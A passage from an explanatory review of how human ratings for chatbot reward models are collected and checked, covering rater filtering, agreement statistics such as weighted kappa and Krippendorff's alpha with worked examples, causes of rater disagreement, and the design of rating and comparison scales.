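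Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, also gave the raters' written reasons to a separate group of workers and asked them to edit the replies accordingly. Early on, many editors ignored this feedback and changed whatever they thought needed changing. These edits shortened the replies by 122 characters on average, and the researchers suspect that editors found deleting text easier than writing it. Editors later redid such tasks. The team could recognise the bad edits because the written feedback showed what needed fixing, which a score alone would not have done.

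Having other people review the ratings catches careless errors and misread questions. At least two people reviewed every HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 annotation, in addition to automated checks that the papers do not describe. The reviews were part of the vendor's own quality control, so the reviewers probably used the same guidelines as the raters. They would miss mistakes that the guidelines encourage or that most people make.

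The last resort is to remove raters. For HelpSteer2, the vendor discarded the work of raters it considered "untrusted" or who consistently disagreed with others. Together with the other filters, this removed about half of the annotations. Such a rule can also exclude raters with unusual expertise, who may disagree with the majority just as careless raters do. The HelpSteer3 team read early feedback and concluded that a lone dissenter was usually mistaken, for example when one rater found a reply slightly helpful and four found it perfectly helpful. That supports the rule, but the inspection was informal and the researchers again decided who was right.

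### Raters who ask a chatbot

All these checks assume that a person is doing the work. To test this, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) paid Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts, recorded their keystrokes, and trained a classifier to recognise machine-written text. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, they estimated that 33 to 46% of the workers had used a language model. In a follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that around 30% of workers used one when given no instructions about it. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half.

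Both experiments measured writing, so the figures may not carry over to rating. Choosing a number takes little effort, so raters have less reason to use a chatbot for it, but it also leaves no text for a classifier to examine. Requiring 250 words of explanation as proof of thought gives raters more reason to use one.

Raters who have a chatbot do the rating may also pass the other checks more easily. If three people paste the same two replies into the same chatbot, they will probably get similar verdicts, and a filter that keeps raters who agree will keep all three. The labels would then reflect the chatbot's preferences. HelpSteer3-Preference (Wang et al.) cites evidence that GPT-4, for instance, favours its own replies and those of models trained to imitate it.

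The HelpSteer3 projects allowed raters to use search engines but not language models. Wang and colleagues report that both of their vendors took several measures to enforce the ban, but do not say what these were or how often the vendors caught anyone. The ban has a legal motive as well as a scientific one. The HelpSteer papers point out that OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' output to develop competing models, so text pasted from ChatGPT could make a dataset risky for a company to use.

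### From crowdworkers to specialists

HelpSteer2 left out prompts with computer code because its raters lacked the expertise to judge them. A year later, HelpSteer3-Preference hired specialists, requiring a relevant degree to rate science and mathematics replies, software engineering experience to rate code, and fluency to rate replies in other languages. These three groups labelled 54% of the pairs of replies. Hiring for expertise also changed where raters lived. The United States was home to 57% of the raters who handled general prompts and 25% of those who handled code. Another 35% of the code raters lived in India or Egypt.

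Large developers seem to have moved the same way. Lambert says professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular language models, and buyers must book raters for mathematics or coding weeks ahead. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025, despite having the strongest language models.

Specialists should help most where ordinary raters share a gap in their knowledge. Ten textile chemists, for example, would not give the hot-water advice a 4. Specialist training helps less with questions of taste or severity, such as whether a correct but long-winded reply deserves a 3 or a 4. The amount by which specialists improve the labels is also hard to measure. Reward models trained on HelpSteer3-Preference beat earlier ones by about 10 percentage points on two public tests, but the dataset was also more than four times the size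 of its predecessor and used newer prompts and replies.

The vendor managing the raters may affect their ratings as much as their expertise does. Scale AI managed the raters for general, science and code prompts, and all three groups most often judged one reply "better" than the other. Translated managed the multilingual raters, who gave more cautious answers such as "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the replies closer in quality. Neither explanation is complete, because the code prompts came from the same source as the multilingual ones, and Scale AI also supplied the HelpSteer2 raters, who had been as cautious as Translated's. If training is the cause, a "slightly better" from one vendor's raters may reflect as strong a preference as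 a "better" from the other's.

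## Measuring whether raters agree

InstructGPT's hiring test, HelpSteer2's filters and the removal of "untrusted" raters all depended on how often people gave the same labels. Projects usually report agreement as one number for a whole dataset, such as 73% or 0.79. They use different formulas, and the same ratings can look worthless under one formula and good under another.

### Two raters and five replies

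Suppose raters A and B score the same five replies from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent).

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 | Reply 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Rater B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Raw agreement is the share of replies that get identical scores. A and B match only on the last reply, so their raw agreement is 20%.

People who click at random also match now and then. Cohen's kappa, named after the statistician Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

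κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if both raters kept their own mix of scores but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Rater A uses each score once, so with random assignment A has a one in five chance of matching any score B gives. That makes pₑ 0.2, the same as pₒ, so kappa is 0.

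Yet A and B are clearly not guessing. B is one point more generous wherever the scale has room, and both put the replies in the same order except for B's tie at the top. Plain kappa misses this because it treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses:

κ (weighted) = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ eᵢⱼ)

In this formula, oᵢⱼ is the share of replies that A scored i and B scored j, eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance, and wᵢⱼ is the penalty for that combination. Quadratic weights set the penalty to (i − j)², so a four-point gap carries 16 times the penalty of a one-point gap. The numerator is then the average squared gap between the two raters' scores for the same reply, which is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 5 = 0.8. The denominator is the average squared gap across all 25 pairings of one of A's scores with one of B's, which is 100 / 25 = 4.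 Quadratically weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.8 / 4 = 0.80.

Linear weights, which use the gap between two ratings instead of its square, give 0.50. The same ten scores produce a kappa of 0, 0.50 or 0.80, depending on how lightly the formula penalizes small disagreements compared with large ones.

Krippendorff's alpha, named after the researcher Klaus Krippendorff, works in a similar way:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

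Dₒ is the average disagreement between scores for the same reply, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between any two scores in the dataset. Researchers choose how to measure disagreement. Interval alpha uses the squared difference between two scores. With this measure, Dₒ is again 0.8 and Dₑ is 4.09, so alpha is about 0.80. Ordinal alpha uses the number of ratings that lie between the two scores, and comes to 0.81.

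The intraclass correlation (ICC) treats the scores as interval data and compares the variation between replies with the variation between raters. It has several versions. *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* (2026), a paper on document search, uses this one:

ICC = (MSR − MSE) / (MSR + (k − 1) × MSE)

MSR measures how much the replies' average scores vary, MSE measures the variation left after accounting for differences between replies and between raters, and k is the number of raters. For A and B the result is (4.1 − 0.1) / (4.1 + 0.1) = 0.95. The paper calls this version a measure of absolute consistency, but the formula ignores one rater being steadily harsher than the other, which is why the result is so high here. A version that counts this difference gives 0.83.

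Which result is right depends on what the developers need. If a 4 has to mean the same thing whoever gave it, B's generosity is an error. It also does damage if A scores some replies and B scores others, because unless the developers correct for severity, the reward model would be trained on differences between the raters as if they were differences in quality. If A and B both score every reply and the developers care only about which replies are better, B's generosity hardly matters.

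### Which measure fits five-point ratings

*Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures for language research, recommends weighted kappa for ordinal scales. It describes alpha as more flexible because it works with any number of raters and with missing scores. For two raters using a five-point scale, quadratically weighted kappa is a reasonable choice, though squaring the gaps between scores treats the steps of the scale as equal. When there are many raters and each scores only some of the replies, ordinal alpha suits the data better. The ICC formula above can be used only if every rater has scored every reply.

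Large rating projects almost never have every rater score every reply. HelpSteer2's roughly 1,000 raters seldom scored the same replies, and Wang and colleagues give this as their reason for choosing Cohen's kappa over alpha. The reason is odd, since alpha can handle such data. The choice probably made little difference, because quadratically weighted kappa and interval alpha are almost identical when one pools thousands of pairs of scores and counts each pair in both orders.

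### Published figures

NVIDIA's HelpSteer projects report some of the highest agreement, and much of it comes from filtering. Three to five people compared each pair of replies for HelpSteer2-Preference, and Wang and colleagues calculated a quadratically weighted kappa of 0.489 for the raw labels. They then kept the three closest labels for each pair and dropped any pair where those three were more than two points apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. When they also dropped pairs whose average label rounded to zero, it reached 0.878.

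In an invented example, five raters answer −3, −1, 1, 2 and 3, where negative numbers favour reply A. The rule drops the two raters who preferred A and keeps the other three, so the pair enters the dataset as "B better" with three raters in fair agreement. Filtering like this may well produce better training data, but a kappa calculated afterwards is poor evidence of how much people agree.

HelpSteer2's absolute ratings went through similar steps. Kappa for helpfulness was 0.465 in the initial collection, 0.706 after the team clarified its guidelines and discarded outlying labels and low-agreement raters, and 0.791 after a final filter.

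In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) analyzed HelpSteer2's individual labels, including those for pairs that the HelpSteer2 team had excluded. They subtracted one of each rater's two helpfulness scores from the other to get a preference, and found a kappa of 0.389. They found a lower kappa, 0.268, for MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs in which four people rated their preference within each pair on a five-point scale.

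Older projects mostly report agreement as a raw percentage. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) excluded ties, so that a random rater would match 50% of the time, and found that raters agreed in 72% of comparisons. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues report 73% among screened raters and 77% among those hired without the screening test. These figures are no evidence that the test increased agreement, though the two groups may have judged different replies.

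Bai and colleagues compared crowdworkers' choices for Anthropic's 2022 assistant with their own on about 320 examples and found 63% agreement, which they called poor. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) reports that new raters who judged some of the same data matched the original crowdworkers 59% of the time, with an alpha of 0.25 among the new raters.

Several datasets cover narrower tasks. *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in chatbots, had three people choose between replies. *UDHRBench* (2026) had two people judge whether replies were in line with human rights, on three levels. In *SocialPersona* (2026), three people scored 30 personalised chatbot replies for fluency, concreteness and coverage of the user's interests.

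| Source and data | Kind of label | Raters | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 helpfulness | Absolute rating, 0 to 4 | 3 to 5 per reply | Quadratic kappa | 0.47 at first, 0.79 after filtering |
| Zhang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | Difference between two absolute ratings | 3 to 5 per pair | Quadratic kappa | 0.39 |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2-Preference | Graded comparison without ties | 3 to 5 per pair | Quadratic kappa | 0.49 at first, 0.88 after filtering |
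| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer3-Preference | Graded comparison without ties | 3 to 5 per pair | Quadratic kappa | 0.89 after filtering |
| Zhang and colleagues, MultiPref | Five-point graded comparison | 4 per pair | Quadratic kappa | 0.27 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, InstructGPT | Comparison | Screened raters with one another | Raw agreement | 73% |
| Bai and colleagues, Anthropic's assistant | Comparison | Crowdworkers with researchers | Raw agreement | 63% |
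| *Tracing How Annotators Think*, Anthropic's data | Comparison | New raters with one another | Alpha | 0.25 |
| *AttuneBench* | Comparison | 3, in pairs | Plain kappa | −0.02 to 0.23 |
| *UDHRBench* | Absolute rating, three levels | 2 | Quadratic kappa | 0.80 |
| *SocialPersona* | Absolute ratings of three qualities | 3 | Ordinal alpha | 0.65 to 0.79 |

Few of these figures are directly comparable. When raters choose between two replies and each side wins about equally often, plain kappa is twice the raw agreement minus 1, so InstructGPT's 73% corresponds to about 0.45 and Anthropic's 63% to about 0.26. But Anthropic compared crowdworkers with researchers, so its closest match is a figure from *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, whose raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time on one set of summaries. Anthropic's figure may be lower because an open-ended conversation is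 harder to judge than a summary, and Bai and colleagues also suspected that their 320 examples were unusually difficult.

HelpSteer3-Preference and its predecessor, HelpSteer2-Preference, used nearly the same question and filters, so their kappas can be fairly compared at the same stage of filtering. Wang and colleagues compare their 0.890 with the earlier 0.878, but they appear to have included pairs with an average of zero, in which case the matching figure from HelpSteer2-Preference is 0.843. MultiPref's 0.268 is also roughly comparable with the unfiltered 0.489 from HelpSteer2-Preference, though only MultiPref allowed ties. The difference between *UDHRBench*'s 0.80 and MultiPref's 0.27 does not show that *UDHRBench* had better raters, because its two raters had written the questions themselves and were applying three levels of one standard rather than comparing replies on overall quality.

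### When nearly every reply gets the same score

Kappa and alpha both divide by the disagreement expected by chance, so they can be very low when raters give almost every item the same rating. *PairPref* (2026) reports an extreme case in which two people checked 200 pairs of test materials. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed on 99.5%. Chance agreement was also 99.5%, so kappa was 0. On another question, both gave the same answer all 400 times, which leaves kappa undefined because the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

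Something similar probably explains HelpSteer2's low agreement on coherence, where kappa was only 0.43 after all the filtering. The average coherence score was 3.64 out of 4, so most replies were close to the top. A rough calculation from the published spread of scores suggests that raters were no further apart in points on coherence than on helpfulness. Helpfulness had a kappa of 0.79 because the replies differed much more in helpfulness. The low kappa for coherence is still a useful warning to developers that the labels do little to separate one reply from another, but it doesn't show that the raters were careless.

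The makeup of a sample can also raise kappa. *UDHRBench* ensured that at least a third of the replies in its agreement sample were out of line with human rights. This gave the two raters clear differences to find, and the same raters might have had a lower kappa on a random sample with fewer such replies.

In HelpSteer3-Preference, raters managed by Scale AI had a kappa of 0.896 on general prompts, compared with 0.857 for Translated's multilingual raters. Scale AI's raters also gave stronger judgements, but by the same rough calculation, the typical gap between raters was about the same in both groups. If Scale AI trained its raters to use the ends of the scale, that alone could have raised kappa without making them any better at recognising good replies.

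High agreement does not show that raters applied the intended standard. If a chatbot recommends washing a wool sweater in hot water and none of the raters know that this can shrink it, they may all give the answer the same high rating. Agreement coefficients cannot reveal a mistake that all the raters share, so developers need evidence from outside the ratings.

Researchers often attach verbal labels to these coefficients, but the labels are conventions that vary. *SocialPersona* calls an alpha between 0.67 and 0.80 "moderate", while *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* calls anything above 0.667 "acceptable". *Tracing How Annotators Think* describes 0.25 as "fair" and within the usual range for subjective tasks. How much agreement a project needs also depends on how many people score each reply. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, one rater matched the researchers 72% of the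 time, and the majority of three raters matched them 77%.

### Why raters disagree

A low coefficient doesn't show why raters disagree. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a review of research on disagreement, divides the sources into the data, the task and the raters, and separates systematic variation from random variation. Four causes recur in chatbot ratings. A careless rater skims the jumper reply and misses the mention of hot water. Unclear instructions make raters decide for themselves whether a rude but correct answer is helpful. Ambiguous prompts have more than one sensible reading. When a user told a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a database program), one reply described the server and another began acting as one. Raters' values can also differ, for example on whether a chatbot should suggest ways to discipline a pet physically.

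Zhang and colleagues examined pairs on which raters had chosen opposite replies and at least one rater felt strongly. These pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. Three of the researchers sorted 50 disagreements from each dataset by likely cause, allowing several causes per pair. Differences in length or detail contributed to 38% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, ambiguous prompts to 20% and 22%, and errors in the replies to 14% and 24%. The researchers concluded that most disagreements came from individual taste rather than raters' mistakes.

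This conclusion is plausible but hard to establish from the labels alone. The researchers read the replies and inferred why raters might have disagreed. Most pairs of replies differ in length, so a disagreement caused by a random click could easily be mistaken for one about length. The three researchers also agreed only moderately on the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

Identifying carelessness requires having the same person judge the same replies again on another day. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two chatbot replies to their own past questions on a five-point scale, and three days later ten of them repeated 75 of the comparisons. They chose the same side in 68% of cases, rising to 74% when they had first said "much better" and falling to 59% when they had said "slightly better". If two raters had identical tastes and were both this inconsistent,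 they would agree only about 68% of the time. That is close to the rates of agreement between raters for InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant, so inconsistency within each rater could account for much of the disagreement. The sample is too small and the task too unusual to support a stronger conclusion.

A rater can score the same exchange differently without being careless. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked at 44 cases where someone had given an identical exchange scores at least 15 points apart on a scale of about 100. One person had scored a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases involved no real preference. In another 14, they thought the person had formed an opinion on the spot, with a different consideration in mind each time. For example, a rater can see a neutral answer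 about whether a celebrity was a good role model as balanced on one occasion and evasive on another.

Inconsistent raters may also bias the average rating. In a dataset of harm ratings, the same researchers found that the less consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points less harmful, out of 100, than the more consistent half did. Part of this gap may come from the scale itself, because people who rate nearly everything close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent.

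Repeated ratings cannot separate the other causes of disagreement. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who takes "helpful" to mean informative and someone who takes it to mean emotionally supportive may each be consistent. To separate these causes, a project team would have to change the instructions or the prompt for a random half of the raters and see whether their ratings become more similar.

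| Main cause of disagreement | Same rater scores the reply again | Clearer instructions | Clearer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Score often changes | Little effect | Little effect |
| Unclear instructions | Score mostly stays the same | Raters move closer | Little effect |
| Ambiguous prompt | Score mostly stays the same | Little effect | Raters move closer |
| Differing values | Score mostly stays the same | Little effect | Little effect |

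The results would rarely be this clean, partly because clear instructions can override people's values as well as correct misunderstandings. If the guidelines tell raters to prefer the shorter of two similar replies, people who like long replies will comply, and agreement will rise even though everyone had already understood the task. Raters' written reasons would help distinguish the two cases. Having every rater score a shared set of replies would also help, by showing whether the same people agree with each other across many prompts, as they probably would if they shared values or a reading of the instructions.

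The form of the question matters too, because raters can choose different replies while finding both acceptable. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked Malaysian participants to accept or reject three replies to each prompt. Three people judged each prompt's replies, and for 79% of the 107 prompts, a majority accepted at least two. In one example, Malaysia's independence can be dated to 1957 or 1963, depending on whether one means the Federation of Malaya or the larger country that succeeded it. If participants had been asked to compare such answers, they would have had to choose one, and different choices would have counted as disagreement. But the 79% also needs a correction for chance. Participants accepted 65% of all replies, and if they had done so at random, a majority would still have accepted two or more replies for about 80% of prompts. The result shows that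 people were willing to accept several replies, but it is weak evidence that they agreed on which ones.

Researchers disagree about whether training methods should treat disagreement between raters as error or as a real difference in taste. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, assume that each pair has one true preference, and they give less weight to raters who seem to miss it. That makes sense when a rater has missed a detail in a reply, but it also treats a minority taste, such as a liking for shorter replies, as an error. Bai and colleagues found a little evidence that some disagreement is error, since their largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers it had learned from did. But the most widely used feedback datasets rarely contain repeated ratings by the same person, so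 their users usually have to assume one view or the other.

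## Choosing the scale

Part of the disagreement between raters comes from how the question is designed. A rater who likes a reply apart from one mistake may give it a 2, a 3 or a 4, depending on how the project labels the numbers. Designers also decide how many points the scale has, whether raters can declare a tie, whether to ask for one score or several, and whether to show one reply or two. Lambert calls interface design more of an art than a science, because few people have studied how small changes affect the answers. Most of the existing experiments are small, and many are not about chatbots.

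### What the numbers stand for

Suppose a user asks for a short history of the Eiffel Tower. The chatbot writes three clear paragraphs, all accurate except that they date the opening to 1899 instead of 1889. HelpSteer2's raters scored helpfulness and correctness separately from 0 to 4, and the guidelines from Wang and colleagues include these phrases:

| Score | Helpfulness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
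| 4 | "extremely helpful and completely aligned" | "without false, misleading, or hallucinated information" |
| 3 | "some room for improvement" | "no misleading information or hallucinations" |
| 2 | "misses the overall goal" | "a mix of correct and incorrect information" |
| 1 | "borderline unhelpful" | "mostly wrong or incomplete" |
| 0 | "not useful or helpful at all" | "completely incorrect" |

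The wrong date rules out a 4 or a 3 for correctness, so the reply should get a 2. If the chatbot had left the date out, it could have had a 3, which allows a little missing information. A chatbot therefore scores higher for omitting a fact than for getting it wrong. That is sensible, but raters could not have guessed it from the numbers alone. They may also miss it in the guidelines, because the description of a 3 opens with "mostly accurate and correct", which fits the Eiffel Tower reply well, and a rater in a hurry might stop reading there. Giving the reply a 3 instead of a 2 would raise its HelpSteer2 reward by 0.8, more than an extra point of helpfulness would.

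The jumper reply also has one mistake among otherwise sound advice, so it should get a 2 for correctness too. A wrong date does little harm, but hot water can ruin the jumper. As worded, the correctness scale measures how much of a reply is wrong, not how much harm the mistake does. The helpfulness score can make up for this if raters give the Eiffel Tower reply a 3 and the jumper reply a 0 or 1.

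A scale can also account for the harm a mistake does. *WebGPT* (2021) describes an OpenAI system that answered questions by searching the web. Its raters usually compared two answers, but when they saw only one, they rated it from "very bad" to "very good". The instructions defined "bad" as about as helpful as no answer and "very bad" as worse than no answer. On this scale the Eiffel Tower reply is probably "good", while the jumper reply is "very bad", since the user would have done better to leave the stain alone. The lowest rating on HelpSteer2's helpfulness scale is "not useful", so a harmful reply and an irrelevant one can both get a 0.

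### How many steps

Extra steps on an absolute scale help only if raters can use them consistently. Rounding an opinion to the nearest whole point introduces a typical error of about 0.3 points. In HelpSteer2's initial collection, one rater's typical error was about 0.9 points, according to a rough calculation from the kappa and the published spread of scores. Rounding accounts for only about a tenth of the total squared error, so a ten-point scale would have made a single score only slightly more accurate. Rounding matters more when one person judges two similar replies, because that person's severity affects both scores equally, leaving small differences that rounding can hide.

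Comparison scales differ in how many degrees of preference they offer and in how they treat ties.

| Project | What the rater can answer | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | A much better, A better, equally good, B better, B much better | Allowed |
| Llama 2 | A or B, then significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better / unsure | Not allowed, but the weakest answer comes close |
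| Anthropic's 2022 assistant | Eight steps from strongly A to strongly B | Not allowed |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | −3, −2 or −1 for the first reply, 1, 2 or 3 for the second, or "Neither response is valid" | Not allowed |

The degree of preference carries information. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on a family of chatbots, reports how often a reward model picked the same reply as the raters. For helpfulness, they agreed on 81% of pairs that raters had marked "significantly better", 68% of those marked "better", 61% for "slightly better", and 55% for "negligibly better / unsure". Guessing would have given 50%. The reward model therefore learned very little from the weakest preferences, or at least very little that it could apply to new pairs.

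*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed through repeated comparisons that weak preferences are also less stable, and therefore tested its models only on the "much better" pairs.

The raters for HelpSteer2-Preference also scored each reply separately, so their scores can be used to check how far apart the degrees of preference are. Wang and colleagues found that 58% of slight preferences came with a one-point difference in helpfulness, and 93% of strong preferences came with a difference of three or four points. Coding "slightly better" as 1 and "much better" as 3 therefore roughly matches the raters' own scores, though they gave both answers in one sitting, so one may have influenced the other.

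Developers have often collected ratings of how strongly people prefer one reply to another, then discarded that detail. WebGPT merged "much better" with "better" before training, and Lambert notes that Anthropic reduced its eight-step scale to a choice between two replies.

### Ties and the middle of the scale

A rater who marks two replies about the jumper as "about the same" may mean any of several things, which developers would want to treat differently.

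| What the rater means | What the developers could do |
|---|---|
| Both replies are good | Train the reward model to give both a high score |
| Both replies are bad | Train it to give both a low score |
| I can't decide which fault matters more | Give the pair less weight |
| I don't know enough about wool | Ask someone who does |

If all four are recorded with the same button, the developers cannot tell them apart afterwards. They may then train the reward model to treat cold and hot water as equally good for washing wool, because three people didn't know how to wash it.

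Llama 2's weakest option, "negligibly better / unsure", doesn't distinguish between replies that are nearly equal and raters who can't tell which is better. The reward model's 55% accuracy on such pairs could mean that the replies were nearly equal, or that raters were guessing about replies that differed a great deal. More raters would help little in the first case, but specialists might identify the better reply in the second.

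Some projects split the middle option into more specific answers. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of synthetic speech in Indian languages, offered "Both Good" and "Both Bad" as separate answers. Meta did something similar for safety by asking raters which of the two replies were safe. Both replies were unsafe in 35% of the safety pairs. Without the safety label, the preferred reply in those pairs would have looked the same in the data as a preferred reply that was safe. HelpSteer2 let raters report low confidence in their correctness scores separately, so a rater who couldn't check a fact didn't have to give a 2, the middle score.

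Without a tie option, raters must pick a side even when two replies are equally good. If three raters each pick "slightly better" for one side at random, all three will pick the same side a quarter of the time, and the pair will enter the training data as a unanimous preference. The rest of the time they will split two to one, and their average will round to zero. HelpSteer2-Preference excluded the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero. Some of these were probably close calls that raters would have marked as ties, and others may have been pairs on which raters strongly disagreed.

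Wang and colleagues left out ties because they wanted raters to look harder for differences. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of experts judging aesthetic quality, gives this some support. Individual raters called ties in 0% to 26% of comparisons, and those who called more ties agreed less with the group. The researchers suggest that too many ties hide real differences in quality. But a rater who calls ties in a group that seldom does will score low on agreement even when the items are equal.

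Forcing raters to pick the better response makes most sense when several people judge each pair, because split votes show which pairs are close. With one rater per pair, only a tie button can record a close call, and adding a separate "cannot judge" button has almost no downside.

### One score or several

A single overall score leaves each rater to decide how much a factual error matters compared with, say, a dull style. Separate scores for each quality let the developers decide, provided that raters can judge each quality independently of the others.

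HelpSteer2's raters seem to have had trouble with this. Their helpfulness and correctness scores had a correlation of 0.94, up from 0.85 in the original HelpSteer, so developers could largely predict one score from the other. Wang and colleagues explain that newer chatbots nearly always write coherently, which leaves accuracy as the main thing that makes one reply more helpful than another. That is plausible, but raters who find a mistake may also lower every score, which would produce the same correlation. In either case, few ratings may combine high helpfulness with middling correctness, the pattern needed to distinguish the Eiffel Tower reply from the jumper reply.

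Verbosity and complexity were more distinct, with correlations of only 0.06 and 0.18 with helpfulness. Both scales describe a reply without judging it. A 4 for verbosity means the reply is long for what the user asked, which may be good or bad. Wang and colleagues argue that such labels help a reward model learn to recognize length and separate it from quality. But raters agreed less on verbosity and complexity, with kappas of 0.55 and 0.43 after all the filtering, compared with 0.79 for helpfulness. In a later test by the same group, a reward model trained on helpfulness alone did slightly better than one trained on all five scores.

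WebGPT's experience was similar. Its raters followed a long procedure for each pair of answers:

1. Read the question and flag it if it makes no sense.
2. Read the first answer, rate how trustworthy its sources are, and mark how well they support each claim.
3. Do the same for the second answer.
4. Compare the answers on unsupported claims, irrelevant material, coherence and other qualities.
5. Compare them on overall usefulness.

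Each comparison took about ten minutes, although raters could skip most of these steps in 90% of tasks. The team trained only on the final comparison. Having the reward model also predict some of the other answers did not significantly improve its accuracy.

The extra questions may still have been worth asking. The team designed the procedure to make the final comparison less ambiguous, and a rater who has checked each claim is more likely to notice a wrong date. The attributes then serve as a checklist, and the developers can ignore the scores. The procedure also narrows the standard, because raters only had to check whether a reliable source or common knowledge supported each claim, not research whether it was true. A false date copied from a trusted website could therefore pass.

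Studies differ on whether raters should give their overall preference before or after answering detailed questions. WebGPT's raters judged the details first. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, raters gave their overall preference first and could not change it when six detailed questions appeared, because the researchers wanted an immediate impression and did not want raters to justify it afterwards. An immediate impression suits synthetic speech, where the aim is largely to learn how listeners react. It suits chatbot replies less well, because a fluent reply can make a good first impression even if it contains a false claim.

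Separating the attributes completely may help. *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2020) cites work by Novikova and colleagues in which ratings became more consistent when people rated one quality for the whole set before moving on to the next. Meta went further, collecting helpfulness and safety comparisons under different guidelines and training a separate reward model for each. With a single score, each rater would have had to decide how much credit to give an unsafe response that can be helpful in a narrow sense, such as instructions for making a bomb.

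### The case for comparisons

The usual argument for comparisons dates back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who proposed a model of comparative judgement in 1927. In the version that statisticians still use, every item has a true quality, and a person comparing two items perceives the difference with some random error:

A wins if quality of A − quality of B + error > 0

An absolute rating has its own error:

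score = quality + error

A score contains more information than a comparison, which gives only a winner, and you can turn two scores into a comparison by seeing which is higher. But raters may make larger errors when they score responses than when they compare them directly, so scores aren't necessarily better to collect.

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) measured the difference between scoring and comparing in seven experiments on Mechanical Turk. In each experiment, they randomly assigned 100 participants either to give numbers or to choose the larger of two items. They then converted the numbers into comparisons so that they could count errors the same way for both groups.

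| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Estimating areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Guessing ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Estimating distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
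| Judging the pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Rating relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing items produced fewer errors in every task than judging them individually. People evidently do not compare two cities' distances by estimating each in miles and subtracting. Comparing was also faster, probably partly because the comparison version grouped the items in pairs and so had fewer questions.

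The largest gaps were in tasks that required an answer in an unfamiliar unit, such as estimating the frequency of a note or the distance between cities. Judging taglines is closer to judging chatbot replies, because both call for an opinion about writing, and the gap for taglines was only 2 percentage points. The taglines and search results had no correct answers, so "errors" in those rows means disagreements between participants, and a shared preference for catchy but misleading taglines would have counted as accuracy.

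Comparisons can have fewer errors per answer than scores and still give a worse final estimate, because each comparison provides less information. If people give n scores, spread evenly over d items, the average squared error per item is dσ²/n, where σ is the typical error of one score. For 100 replies with three ratings each and a typical error of 1 point, that is 100 × 1 / 300, or 0.33. Shah and colleagues proved that, as the number of answers grows, the estimate's error shrinks at the same rate for comparisons as for scores, so comparisons give a better estimate whenever the error in each comparison is low enough. However, their upper and lower limits for the estimate's error from comparisons are at least 400,000 times apart, so a developer cannot use the theorem to find that threshold. They recommend a pilot that measures the error of both methods on items with known answers. *Estimation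 from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) also bases the choice on the amount of error in each method.

The theory also assumes that a chain of comparisons connects all the items. Chatbot projects usually compare only replies to the same prompt, so no chain connects a reply about wool with one about the Eiffel Tower. A reward model has to relate such replies by generalising from the text.

### A test with translations

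Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, studied both formats from the collection of ratings through to the trained system. They worked on machine translation, where quality is easier to check than in a chatbot. Kreutzer had earlier worked on a project that tried to improve the translation of product titles using 148,000 ratings on a five-star scale from users of a shopping site, and failed. That team blamed unreliable ratings, and the new experiment was partly an attempt to find out how to collect better ones.

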